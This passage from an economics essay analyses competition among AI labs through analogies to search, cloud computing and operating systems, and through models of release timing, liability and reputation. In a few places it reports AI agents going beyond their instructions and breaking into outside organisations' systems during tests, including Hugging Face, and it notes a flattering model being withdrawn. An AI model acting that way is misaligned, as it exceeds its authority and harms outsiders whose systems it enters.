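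Judge Amit Mehta ruled on remedies a year later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains how default placements and search data reinforced each other. Every search gives Google more evidence of what people mean and which results they find useful. This helps most with rare, local and recent queries. Someone who types "us open" probably wants golf in June and tennis in September, and a search engine with more users can detect the change sooner. Google's contracts covered half of all queries, so its rivals received too few searches to improve. Their weaker results made it harder for them to attract users.

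Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested why people stay by paying some of them to leave. They recruited Americans who searched on desktop computers and installed a browser extension that recorded each person's searches. Their results cover the 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months. At the start, 96% of participants did most of their searching on Google. The researchers assigned these Google users to groups at random:

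| Offer to Google users | Moved to Bing at first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A free choice of search engine, with help changing the default | 1.2% | |
| $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then a free choice | 58% | 33% of those who had moved chose to stay |
| $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder afterwards | 81% | 46% of those who had moved still used Bing after two months |

About 19% of the people offered payment to use Bing for two weeks later chose it freely, compared with 1.2% of those who chose without trying it. Two-thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. In the two-day group, 42% of those still on Bing said they had forgotten to change back or hadn't bothered.

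From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the trouble of switching hardly matters, but that about a third of users never think about which search engine they use. Their model predicts that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention and knew how good Google and Bing were. Google would still have about three-quarters of the market, because most people prefer it.

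In the model, a screen asking people to choose a search engine would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise it by 39 points but leave the average user worse off by $73 a year, since many people who strongly prefer Google would never change back. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later works better in the model, taking 15 points from Google while leaving users almost no worse off.

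The experiment gives less support to the court's view of data. Using Bing's own records, the researchers estimate that access to all of Google's data would raise the click rate on Bing's results from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work speculative, and a click doesn't show whether someone found the answer. People also reacted little to worse results. When the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, Bing's share fell by 3.4 points. That drop could be chance, although the data are also compatible with a fall of 9 points.

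The participants were online survey takers, and switching may be harder on a phone. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google in lawsuits.

If chatbots work like search engines, many people stay with ChatGPT because they have never spent two weeks with anything else. Putting a rival's assistant on their phones would then lead more of them to switch than tools that transfer their saved memories, because few of them would be staying to keep those memories.

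### Generative AI in the Google case

The first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing in the Google search case testified that AI chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines, which no witness had said at the original trial. Judge Mehta extended some of the remedies to AI. He found that AI companies were competing fiercely and that each new model was only slightly better than the last. Yet one company, OpenAI, had most of the users, having estimated its own share of the American market at about 85% in December 2024.

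The District Court found that Google's models had no distinct advantage in factual accuracy or on other technical benchmarks, even though Google had collected search queries for more than 25 years. Search data can still help a chatbot through grounding, in which the chatbot searches the web and bases its answer on what it finds. OpenAI asked Google for a grounding partnership, and Google declined. OpenAI was also unhappy with the quality of outside search providers, so it began building its own index of the web.

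Judge Mehta barred exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app as well as for its search engine. Google may still pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but it can't stop the phone maker from installing a rival too, or require it to keep Gemini for more than a year in return for the money. A lab that loses such a deal can therefore soon try again. Google must also share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. The judge refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for placement.

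The judge allowed the payments partly because AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* objects that none of them had a customer base close to Google's, and that Google was already adding AI to all its products. The evidence at the hearing was mixed. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots, but Google's AI summaries had increased its American searches by 1.5% to 2%. Gemini's later growth through Android supports the article's objection, though ChatGPT still has far more users than Gemini.

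The remedies have hardly begun to work. The court issued its final judgment in December 2025, with a six-year term, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026) reports that at the end of October 2026 the judge was worried about continuing delays in preparing for data sharing.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best search results and earned them the most money (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). The government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The court will hear arguments in January (Perlman, *DC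 Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

### Cloud computing: expensive to build and expensive to leave

Cloud customers usually know their alternatives, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1% change provider in a year. According to the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. Google was third with 5% to 10%.

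High fixed costs keep the number of large cloud providers small. A new provider has to build and equip data centres, and it can't recover most of that money if it fails. Amazon and Microsoft have earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, so an oligopoly can stay very profitable when customers find it hard to leave.

Part of the difficulty of switching clouds is the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month to store 500 terabytes, and the fee is 5 cents per gigabyte. Moving everything to a competitor would cost $25,000 in fees, or two and a half months of storage. Rewriting the company's software for the new cloud can cost much more, because each cloud has its own features and interfaces and the staff know only some of them. Large customers often use a second cloud but still spend most of their money with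 one provider.

The CMA did not object to contracts that commit customers to spending a certain amount, because rivals can profitably compete against these contracts. It was more worried about how Microsoft prices its other software. Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for products such as Windows Server than it charges its own cloud customers, which makes those products more expensive to run on other clouds.

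Market shares can change even when almost nobody switches. Spending on cloud services in the UK has grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020, and at that rate about 41% of each year's spending comes from growth over the previous two years. A provider that wins most of the new work gains share quickly even if its rivals keep all their customers. Anthropic's rise fits this pattern, since OpenAI's revenue was growing too. When growth slows, a better product that arrives late has much less new spending to win.

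Leaving a cloud provider is becoming cheaper. The CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026) sets out changes that Amazon and Microsoft promised in March. Their UK customers who switch have at least 180 days to move their data out for free, and both companies are building direct connections to competing clouds. The regulator also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least somewhat. It is too early to tell whether more customers will leave.

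The CMA also planned to investigate Microsoft's business software from May 2026, partly because companies now get AI assistants inside programs they already use. A lab with a better agent may struggle to sell it if the agent can't work properly with the customer's Microsoft files.

### Operating systems: the applications barrier

An operating system is worth little without programs to run on it. In his 1999 findings of fact in United States v. Microsoft, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that people bought Windows because it had the most applications, and developers wrote for Windows because it had the most users. He called this the applications barrier to entry. Windows had more than 90% of its market throughout the 1990s and at least 70,000 applications. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars attracting developers to its rival system, OS/2, but OS/2 peaked at about 2,500 applications and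 10% of the market.

The barrier to competing with Windows would have been lower if developers could have written one program that ran on every operating system. Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java offered a way to do this, though neither was yet good enough to replace Windows as a base for most programs. Microsoft used its contracts with computer makers and internet providers to keep Netscape's browser away from users. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly but overturned an order to break up the company.

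The smartphone market settled on two operating systems rather than one. Apple's iOS and Google's Android both survive because phone buyers differ in what they want and can pay, and because most developers of popular apps write for both. The market did not support a third system. Microsoft paid developers to write apps for Windows Phone and wrote some on their behalf, but in 2017 its executive Joe Belfiore said that too few people used the phones for most companies to invest.

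AI agents could develop a similar barrier if toolmakers supported only the leading lab. So far the tools are mostly portable, because the Model Context Protocol lets them work with different labs' models, much as Java was meant to let programs run on different operating systems. Anthropic published the protocol, OpenAI adopted it, and Amazon and Microsoft have added support for it to their clouds. Java, by contrast, was opposed in the 1990s by Microsoft, then the leader in PC operating systems.

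### Which comparison fits AI

| | Search engines | Cloud computing | Operating systems | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | High, for indexing the web | Very high, for data centres | High, for writing software | Very high, and labs pay again for each new model |
| Network effects | Weak among searchers | Moderate, through tools and trained staff | Very strong, through applications | Weak in chat, possible for agents |
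| Data feedback | Strong according to the court, small in the Bing data | Weak | Weak | Unproven in chat, more likely for agents |
| Switching costs | Negligible on a desktop | High | High | Low for chat and many APIs, rising for agents |
| Multi-homing | Rare | Mostly large customers | Rare among users, common among phone app developers | Common among businesses |
| Defaults | Very important | Existing Microsoft software favours Microsoft's cloud | The system comes with the device | Important on phones and in office software |

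Chatbots look most like search engines, since most people use them for free and seldom compare one with another. But ChatGPT won its users before it had any important default position, and Gemini has used defaults to catch up with it. Chatbot users may also have months of saved conversations, which search users don't have. The experiment on search therefore seems more useful for explaining why people ignore rival chatbots than for predicting what they would do after trying one.

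None of the three comparisons fits APIs well. A lab selling through an API has fixed costs like a cloud provider's, but its customers can leave much more easily. It would therefore be a mistake to predict from the cloud market that an early lead in APIs will last for decades.

The market for AI agents is becoming more like cloud computing as agents get harder to replace. It would resemble operating systems only if the best tools stopped working with rival agents. That could happen if a lab withheld features from the common standard, but customers who already use several suppliers have a reason to resist it.

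### Ship first, secure it later

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, argued that insecure software was often a rational business choice. He pointed out that software markets tend to have strong network effects, high fixed costs and high switching costs. All three favour one dominant company, so companies race to become it. A company that spends six more months on security may lose the market to a competitor, so it does better to release a flawed product now and fix it in the third version.

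A company trying to establish an operating system also wants developers to write programs for it, and strict security rules about what a program may do make that harder. Anderson therefore expected companies to leave security out at first and add it once they were dominant, perhaps in a form that also made it harder for customers to switch.

He thought it mattered just as much who paid for failures. When American bank customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud, because they had a reason to spend it well.

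Microsoft's history fits the argument fairly closely. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through computers running its web server software, and the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to look for alternatives. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Microsoft then stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while more than 8,000 developers looked for flaws. This reportedly cost $100 million, little more than a day's revenue.

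The work seems to have improved security. By Microsoft's count, it issued 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, compared with 62 for Windows 2000 in a similar period after release. Bulletins cover only the flaws that people found and reported, so they are an imperfect measure of security.

Two explanations fit the timing. Windows had already won the market for personal computers, so a delay did Microsoft little harm there, which is consistent with Anderson's argument. But Microsoft still had strong rivals in web servers, where the worms gave customers a reason to leave. If the second explanation mattered more, competition helped bring about the change.

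AI labs may never reach the comfortable position that Microsoft had in 2002. If a rival can take the lead every few months, no lab can count on safe profits later to pay for repairs. But labs also have less reason to hurry for a lead that won't last, so Anderson's argument should apply less to APIs than to agents.

An AI lab that runs its own model can change it for every user at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Microsoft couldn't do this with its software in 2002. It released a fix for the flaw behind the Slammer worm six months before the worm struck in January 2003, but many customers hadn't installed it, and Slammer reached about 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. AI labs have the same problem with stolen models and with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

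Repairing a product later makes sense only when the harm builds slowly enough for a repair to stop it. Suppose a flaw in an AI model does $20 million of damage a week and the lab takes five weeks to fix it. The damage totals $100 million, much less than the $1 billion the invented lab in the opening example earned from its two-month lead.

Suppose the invented lab's 1% risk of a $300 billion accident is the risk that its model helps someone start an epidemic. Fixing the model afterward would not bring the epidemic under control, so the lab would have to find the flaw before release. Microsoft could learn from Code Red after release because its customers were still there to receive the next version.

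## Early release: how market share changes the timing of deployment

A lab can test a model for a flaw before release, or release it and see what goes wrong. Choi and colleagues model this choice for two labs that share a market. In their model, the labs decide only when to release, not how much to spend on safety.

### Two labs and two periods

Each lab has a finished model that is unsafe with probability *λ*. It can release the model in the first period, or test it first and decide in the second period whether to release it. A lab that sells a safe model to the whole market makes a profit of 1 per period, and all other amounts are measured in this unit. An unsafe model causes an accident in the period when the lab releases it, and the lab pays *L* in liability. If both labs are selling, each gets half the profit from a safe model or pays half the liability for an unsafe one.

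By the end of the first period, everyone knows whether a released model is safe. The lab keeps selling it if it is safe and otherwise withdraws it, which ends the harm. Tests never flag a safe model as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one. If 10% of models are unsafe and tests catch 80% of those, 2.2% of the models that pass are still unsafe. Waiting for test results also means losing a period of sales. If both periods matter equally, a lab with no rivals would use tests only if they caught more than half of unsafe models. With worse tests, it would release at once or never.

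Two more numbers describe the competition. The correlation *ρ* runs from 0, when the two labs' risks are unrelated, to 1, when their models are either both safe or both unsafe. Lead persistence, *k*, is the share of the market an early lab keeps in the second period after its rival enters. It is 0.5 when an early start brings no lasting advantage and 1 when the latecomer gets nothing. The paper attributes lead persistence to user data, switching costs and AI that speeds up its own development.

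### A rush without a single winner

Suppose tests are perfect, so a lab that waits never has an accident. The immediate value of releasing alone is

Es = (1 − λ) − λL

and the gain from being early is

Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

where *δ* is the weight of the second period relative to the first. The two brackets before (k − ½) multiply to give the probability that both models are safe. Only then do both labs sell in the second period, so only then does a head start win customers from a rival.

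If *λ* is 0.1, *L* is 10, *δ* is 1 and *ρ* is 0.5, then *Es* is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so a lab that releases early expects to lose money at first. Both models are safe with probability 0.855, so *Ep* is 0.855 × (*k* − ½). If the rival waits, a lab gains *Es* + *Ep* by releasing early. If the rival also releases early, the lab gains *Es*/2 + *Ep*, because the two labs split the expected loss.

| *k* | *Ep* | Gain from early release if the rival waits | Gain from early release if the rival releases | Outcome |
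|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.043 | −0.057 | −0.007 | Both wait |
| 0.60 | 0.086 | −0.014 | 0.036 | Both wait or both release |
| 0.70 | 0.171 | 0.071 | 0.121 | Both release |

When *k* is 0.60, each lab wants to do whatever the other does. Both would earn more if both waited, but a lab that expects its rival to release early will do the same. When *k* is 0.70, each lab releases early whatever it expects its rival to do. If a profit of 1 stands for $10 billion, each lab then earns an average of $4.2 billion over the two periods, compared with $4.7 billion if both had waited. A lab that waited while its rival released early would earn $3.0 billion.

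Labs may rush to release even when no single lab would win the whole market. In this example, a rush becomes possible once *k* passes about 0.56 and unavoidable once it passes about 0.62. At a *k* of 0.70, a late lab with a safe model still gets 30% of the market.

Similar technologies make a rush more likely. If two labs build their models similarly, a lab with a safe model will probably face a rival whose model is also safe, so it has more to gain from a head start. The effect is small when the risk is low. As *ρ* rises from 0 to 1 in the example, the *k* that makes a rush unavoidable falls only from 0.62 to 0.61. If half of all models were unsafe, the same change would double the chance that both were safe, and so double the gain from being early.

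### Waiting for the other lab to go first

When tests are imperfect, labs can also wait too long. Suppose the two models share any flaw, so *ρ* is 1, and the chance of a flaw is 12%. Tests catch 80% of unsafe models, an early lab keeps 55% of the market, and *L* and *δ* are as before. One lab's release now tells the other everything it needs to know. A lab's expected earnings, in billions of dollars, are:

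| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Lab releases early | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Lab waits | 4.0 | 2.2 |

Each lab earns more by waiting, whether or not its rival releases early. So both wait and earn $2.2 billion each, although each would earn $2.8 billion if both released early. Early release by both would add an average of $8.8 billion to their combined profit and only $7.7 billion to their combined expected liability.

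Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It costs the labs money but may benefit everyone else. Suppose the benefit customers get from a safe model, beyond what they pay, is four times the profit it earns. If an accident would do $500 billion of damage, society would also prefer both labs to release early, but at $1 trillion it would prefer the delay.

Similarity between labs therefore makes a head start more valuable and a rival's experience more informative. When tests are imperfect and risks are only partly correlated, the paper finds that a larger first-mover advantage moves the market from too little early release towards a rush. Higher risk has the opposite effect, until no lab releases early. But these results assume that liability equals one period's profit and that each model is more likely than not to be unsafe, so they are a poor guide for a lab that thinks its model has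 a 1% chance of being unsafe.

In the example with a 10% risk, the timing of release also depends on how good the tests are. If tests caught only 80% of unsafe models, both labs would release early even at a *k* of 0.55, and together they would earn more than if they both waited. Better tests can make the labs want to wait, but at a *k* of 0.70 they would release early even with perfect tests.

### How much of the harm should a lab pay for?

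Let *D* be the total damage from an accident, including the part the lab pays for, and *C* the benefit to customers of a safe model beyond what they pay. If tests are perfect, a lab without rivals prefers immediate release to waiting when

(1 − λ) − λL > 0

Society prefers it when

(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD > 0

Dividing society's condition by 1 + C turns it into (1 − λ) − λD/(1 + C) > 0, which matches the lab's condition if

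L = D / (1 + C)

The formula also holds for imperfect tests. If *D* is 100 and *C* is 4, the right liability is 20, so the lab pays for a fifth of the damage because it receives a fifth of the benefit. With that liability and perfect tests, the lab would release at once only if the risk was below 1/21, or 4.8%, which is also society's limit. If it had to pay for all the damage, its limit would be about 1%, and it would delay some models that society would want released immediately. If it paid only 10, as in the earlier example, its limit would be 9.1%.

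Raising *L* from 10 to 20 would end the rush in that example at any value of *k*. But the formula doesn't correct for competition. If the damage were 50 instead of 100, a liability of 10 would be right for a single lab, yet two labs would still rush at a *k* of 0.70. Stopping them would take a liability above about 12.4. With imperfect tests, that extra liability could also stop labs from later releasing models that society would want.

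A lab can't pay more than it has. If a profit of 1 stands for $10 billion, a liability of 20 is $200 billion. Anthropic's share sale, the largest on record, raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A lab that could lose only that much would have an effective *L* of 8.1 rather than 20. *Es* would then be positive, so the lab would release at once even without a rival.

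Shareholders may have much more at stake than the lab's cash. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion, and the company could sell more shares to pay a court judgment. But a catastrophe caused by its own model would probably destroy much of that value just when it needed the money. For an accident that did $10 trillion of damage, the formula with a *C* of 4 gives a liability of $2 trillion, more than the company was worth.

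### Making it easier to wait

Choi and colleagues also want to reduce the first-mover advantage. In the example with perfect tests, lowering *k* from 0.70 to 0.55 would make both labs wait. They suggest public support for open-source and open-weight models, which give customers cheaper alternatives to the leader. But a lower *k* also makes it more tempting to let a rival go first. To make labs' risks less alike, they suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, so that more people try different approaches.

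*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an extreme form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would choose together. In an illustrative version with three labs, "takeoff", a period of very rapid AI progress, lasts 18 months under competition and 69 months under a common rule. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less, because its rivals still gain as much by speeding up. Real labs would have good reason to withhold some findings, because publishing them would also help criminals.

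Labs may be able to coordinate without changing *k*. At a *k* of 0.60, they only need to trust each other's promises to wait, because neither gains by releasing early if the other waits, but at 0.70 promises are not enough. Even promises to wait may raise legal problems, since an agreement between competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from working together on safety even when doing so would clearly help.

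A government can set a common delay instead. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages labs to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. If every lab waits 30 days, none falls behind by waiting. But the order is voluntary and explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance requirements, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports. The order might therefore help at a *k* of 0.60, but not at 0.70, where each lab would gain by skipping the wait.

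The draft order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says Trump withdrew an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness. Countries, then, can fear missing out too. Choi and colleagues think mandatory rules based on risk assessment, such as the EU's AI Act, may be necessary, but expect international competition to make them hard to adopt.

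### Release dates and testing times

If labs fear missing out, their releases should come close together. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models aimed at coding by AI agents on the same day (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches*, 2026). In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic's latest model (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available on the same Thursday in July (Platformer, *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*).

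Some of these coincidences could be chance. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the five labs that have led since 2023 typically advance on benchmarks about every 2.6 to 4.8 months. If each released a model every three and a half months on a random weekday, about 40% of releases would fall within a week of another lab's, and two labs would release on the same day about once every two years.

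The July coincidence also depended on the government. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI had first given GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The February launches look more deliberate. But a lab that can match a rival's launch date may have had its model ready for weeks, which would have given it more time for testing.

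Reports about testing time are more direct evidence of a rush. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers just days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 underwent six months of testing, while testers of o3 had only days. People involved also said the testing was less thorough, although software can now run more tests in a day than it once could.

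Those reports appeared while Google was briefly ahead of OpenAI on Epoch's index. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Google, Meta and xAI. This is what the theory predicts when labs gain a lot by being early, although the evidence compares only two models from one company.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The delay followed several incidents in which OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions. It doesn't necessarily mean that competition had weakened, since higher risk can also stop labs from rushing. In the example with perfect tests and a *k* of 0.70, both labs stop rushing if the risk rises from 10% to 13%.

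### Where the model departs from the market

In the model, withdrawing a product ends the harm. Labs can withdraw one quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fable 5 was unavailable within hours, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The dispute seems to have been about whether users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of a broad way to do so (TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*), and it restored access about two and a half weeks later.

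But withdrawing the model would come too late for an accident like the epidemic described earlier, and harm can take longer to discover than to stop. If an unsafe model did as much damage again in the second period, and the lab had to pay for that too, both labs in the perfect-test example would wait at any *k*. If the lab didn't have to pay for the additional damage, both labs would rush as before and do more harm.

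Testing can also cause harm. KTVU lists cases from 2026 in which AI models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests or evaluations. Google's cases happened in May, but the company didn't disclose them until September. In the theoretical model, a rival learns about every accident by the end of the period. If labs keep accidents secret, a rival learns less by waiting and so has less reason to wait. The similarity of these cases also suggests that labs' risks are quite strongly correlated, though similar test arrangements may explain part of it.

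Fear of missing out depends on how liability is divided. When both labs release, each pays only half of the liability for its own unsafe model, presumably because it has only half of the users. That makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. But if a model could cause the same accident however few people used it, a lab would face the full liability whether or not its rival released. In the perfect-test example with a *k* of 0.70, one lab would then release early and the other would wait.

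Price competition can also weaken the rush to release, because it makes the customers a lab wins by releasing early less profitable. In the same example, if profit per customer falls by 10% whenever both labs are selling, both still release early. If it falls by 20%, only one does, and if it falls by 50%, neither does. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues consider small reductions in profit when risks are high and tests are imperfect. Each lab again has less reason to release early, but the two together have even less reason. In one of the cases the appendix covers, this makes a rush against the labs' joint interest more likely.

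The rush could be worse with more than two labs. In Gan's model, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, provided that the industry's total risk for a given share of resources spent on research doesn't depend on that number. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also found that dividing the same resources among more firms increases the danger. Neither result shows what *k* would be for the third or fourth lab to release.

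Finally, labs can release a model in stages. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a first release to defenders alone, such as people who protect computer systems, which leaves attackers one generation behind. It finds that the benefit depends on the gap in capability between the two sides, not on how capable the models are. For a lab in Choi and colleagues' model, selling to a tenth of the market first would reduce the expected loss of releasing early from 0.1 to 0.01, if harm rises in proportion to use. The smaller loss would make early release more tempting, but an accident would do only a tenth of the damage.

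## Whether customers reward safety

In Choi and colleagues' model, a lab that has an accident pays liability and loses the remaining sales of one unsafe product. A real lab may also lose sales of its next product because customers avoid it. If that loss is large enough, the lab has a reason to be careful even where no court would make it pay.

### What a good reputation is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when companies would keep their promises about quality if no court enforced them. In their model, customers can't judge a product until they have bought it. A company can therefore sell poor goods at the full price once, but then every customer hears about it and refuses to pay for high quality from that company again. It stays honest if

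(profit from one year of cheating) / (yearly profit from honesty) < (1 + d) / d

where *d* is the discount rate. For an AI lab, cheating could mean skipping safety tests while telling customers that the model is as safe as ever. Suppose a lab earns $4 billion a year if it tests carefully and could earn $10 billion this year by skipping the tests. At a discount rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 11 and the left-hand side only 2.5, so the lab tests. Cheating would gain it $6 billion once and lose it future profits worth $40 billion.

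This works only if customers pay more than the cost of production. If competition drives the price down to cost, an honest company makes no profit and has nothing to lose by cheating. In the example, suppose a price war cuts the lab's yearly profit by $3.5 billion whether or not it tests. Its future profits are then worth only $5 billion, so it skips the tests even though it knows every customer will find out and leave.

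Rapid turnover of leaders can have the same effect. If rivals would take half of the lab's remaining business every year anyway, the $40 billion shrinks to $3.3 billion. Short-lived leads therefore reduce both the penalty for carelessness and the reward for rushing. But a lab that expects to win its customers back with its next model still has reason to protect its reputation.

Klein and Leffler also found that investments a company can't recover help keep it honest, because it loses them if its customers leave. The cost of training a model is one such investment. Data centres fit the description less well, since a lab that has lost its customers can rent them to a rival, as SpaceX does to Anthropic.

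All of this assumes that customers would find out if a lab skipped the tests. If the lab in the first example thought the chance of being found out was below 15%, it would expect to gain by skipping them.

### Who is hurt, and who can see it coming

Buyers can work out how much an AI tool's reliability is worth to them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 for success. Someone who expects to succeed half the time should bid up to $0.25, and someone who expects to succeed 80% of the time should bid up to $0.40. If the tool might also harm a stranger, they would bid the same amounts unless they cared about the stranger.

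| Risk | Who is hurt | Who can see it in advance | Commercial reward for preventing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | The user and the user's own clients | Buyers, by testing the model on their own work | Strong |
| Data leaks | The customer and the people in its files | Mainly the lab, and partly auditors | Moderate |
| Agents exceeding their authority | The customer, or an outsider whose systems the agent enters | The lab, and customers who run careful trials | Strong if the customer is the victim, weak otherwise |
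| Misuse by criminals | The criminals' victims | The lab and specialist testers | Weak, and negative if safeguards block honest work |
| Loss of control | Potentially everyone | Perhaps nobody reliably | Weak |

Klein and Leffler's theory applies best to wrong answers, because a company can test a model on last month's invoices and stop buying if the model makes too many mistakes.

Safeguards against misuse can make a product worse for the people who pay for it. OpenAI tightened its cyber safeguards for GPT-6.2 and said they might limit some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A security firm affected by this may take its work elsewhere. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because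 it couldn't rely on an American one, according to a former State Department official interviewed by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*.

Customers can't punish a failure the lab hasn't noticed. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems as early as April 2026, but Anthropic discovered this only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its own tests. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," a former defence official told Gallagher and colleagues. A lab that searches for failures and publishes them can therefore look more dangerous than one that never checks.

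Customers may also blame the wrong company. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers can't tell who made a bad product, every seller loses business. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Suppose a careless lab with 30% of the market causes an accident that costs the industry $100 billion in sales. If each lab loses sales in proportion to its market share, the careless lab loses $30 billion and its rivals lose $70 billion, however careful they were.

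Harm to outsiders matters to shareholders mainly when it leads to a lawsuit, a regulation or a lost sale. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

### What customers say they would pay

In a privacy experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to what the expected financial loss justified. People who chose the personalised service bid more than the label was worth to them, although theory predicted that they would bid less than people who avoided the service.

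This result is encouraging for labs that invest in data security, but the label removed the risk completely, which no real lab can promise. An audit certificate would probably be worth less. The bidders were also protecting themselves, so the result doesn't show what they would pay to protect others.

Trust seems to affect whether people will pay for AI agents more than how much they will pay. In the survey reported in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something each month for an agent. Each additional unit of trust was associated with 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to a 60% chance. Among those willing to pay, trust had no clear relation to the amount. A lab might therefore profit from trust by winning customers rather than by charging more, although the survey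 asked about trust in AI generally, not in a particular lab.

Companies give safety-related reasons for their choices too. The Decoder reports that in an a16z survey of large companies, executives who preferred closed models mentioned data security among their reasons, and those who preferred established suppliers mentioned trust. But trusting a supplier can mean expecting it to provide support and stay in business. A company can also insist on strict protection for its own files without considering whether the same model helps criminals.

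Insurance could make buyers care more about harm to outsiders. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. A business whose policy has such an exclusion may have to pay from its own funds if its chatbot defames somebody, so it has a reason to choose one that is less likely to. But the exclusion applies no matter how careful the lab that built the model was. Insurers would reward safety more directly if they charged businesses less for using well-tested models.

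### A weekend of uninstalls

The clearest case of customers leaving over an AI company's conduct began on Saturday 28 February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to work with the US Department of War. Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Over the first four days, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month.

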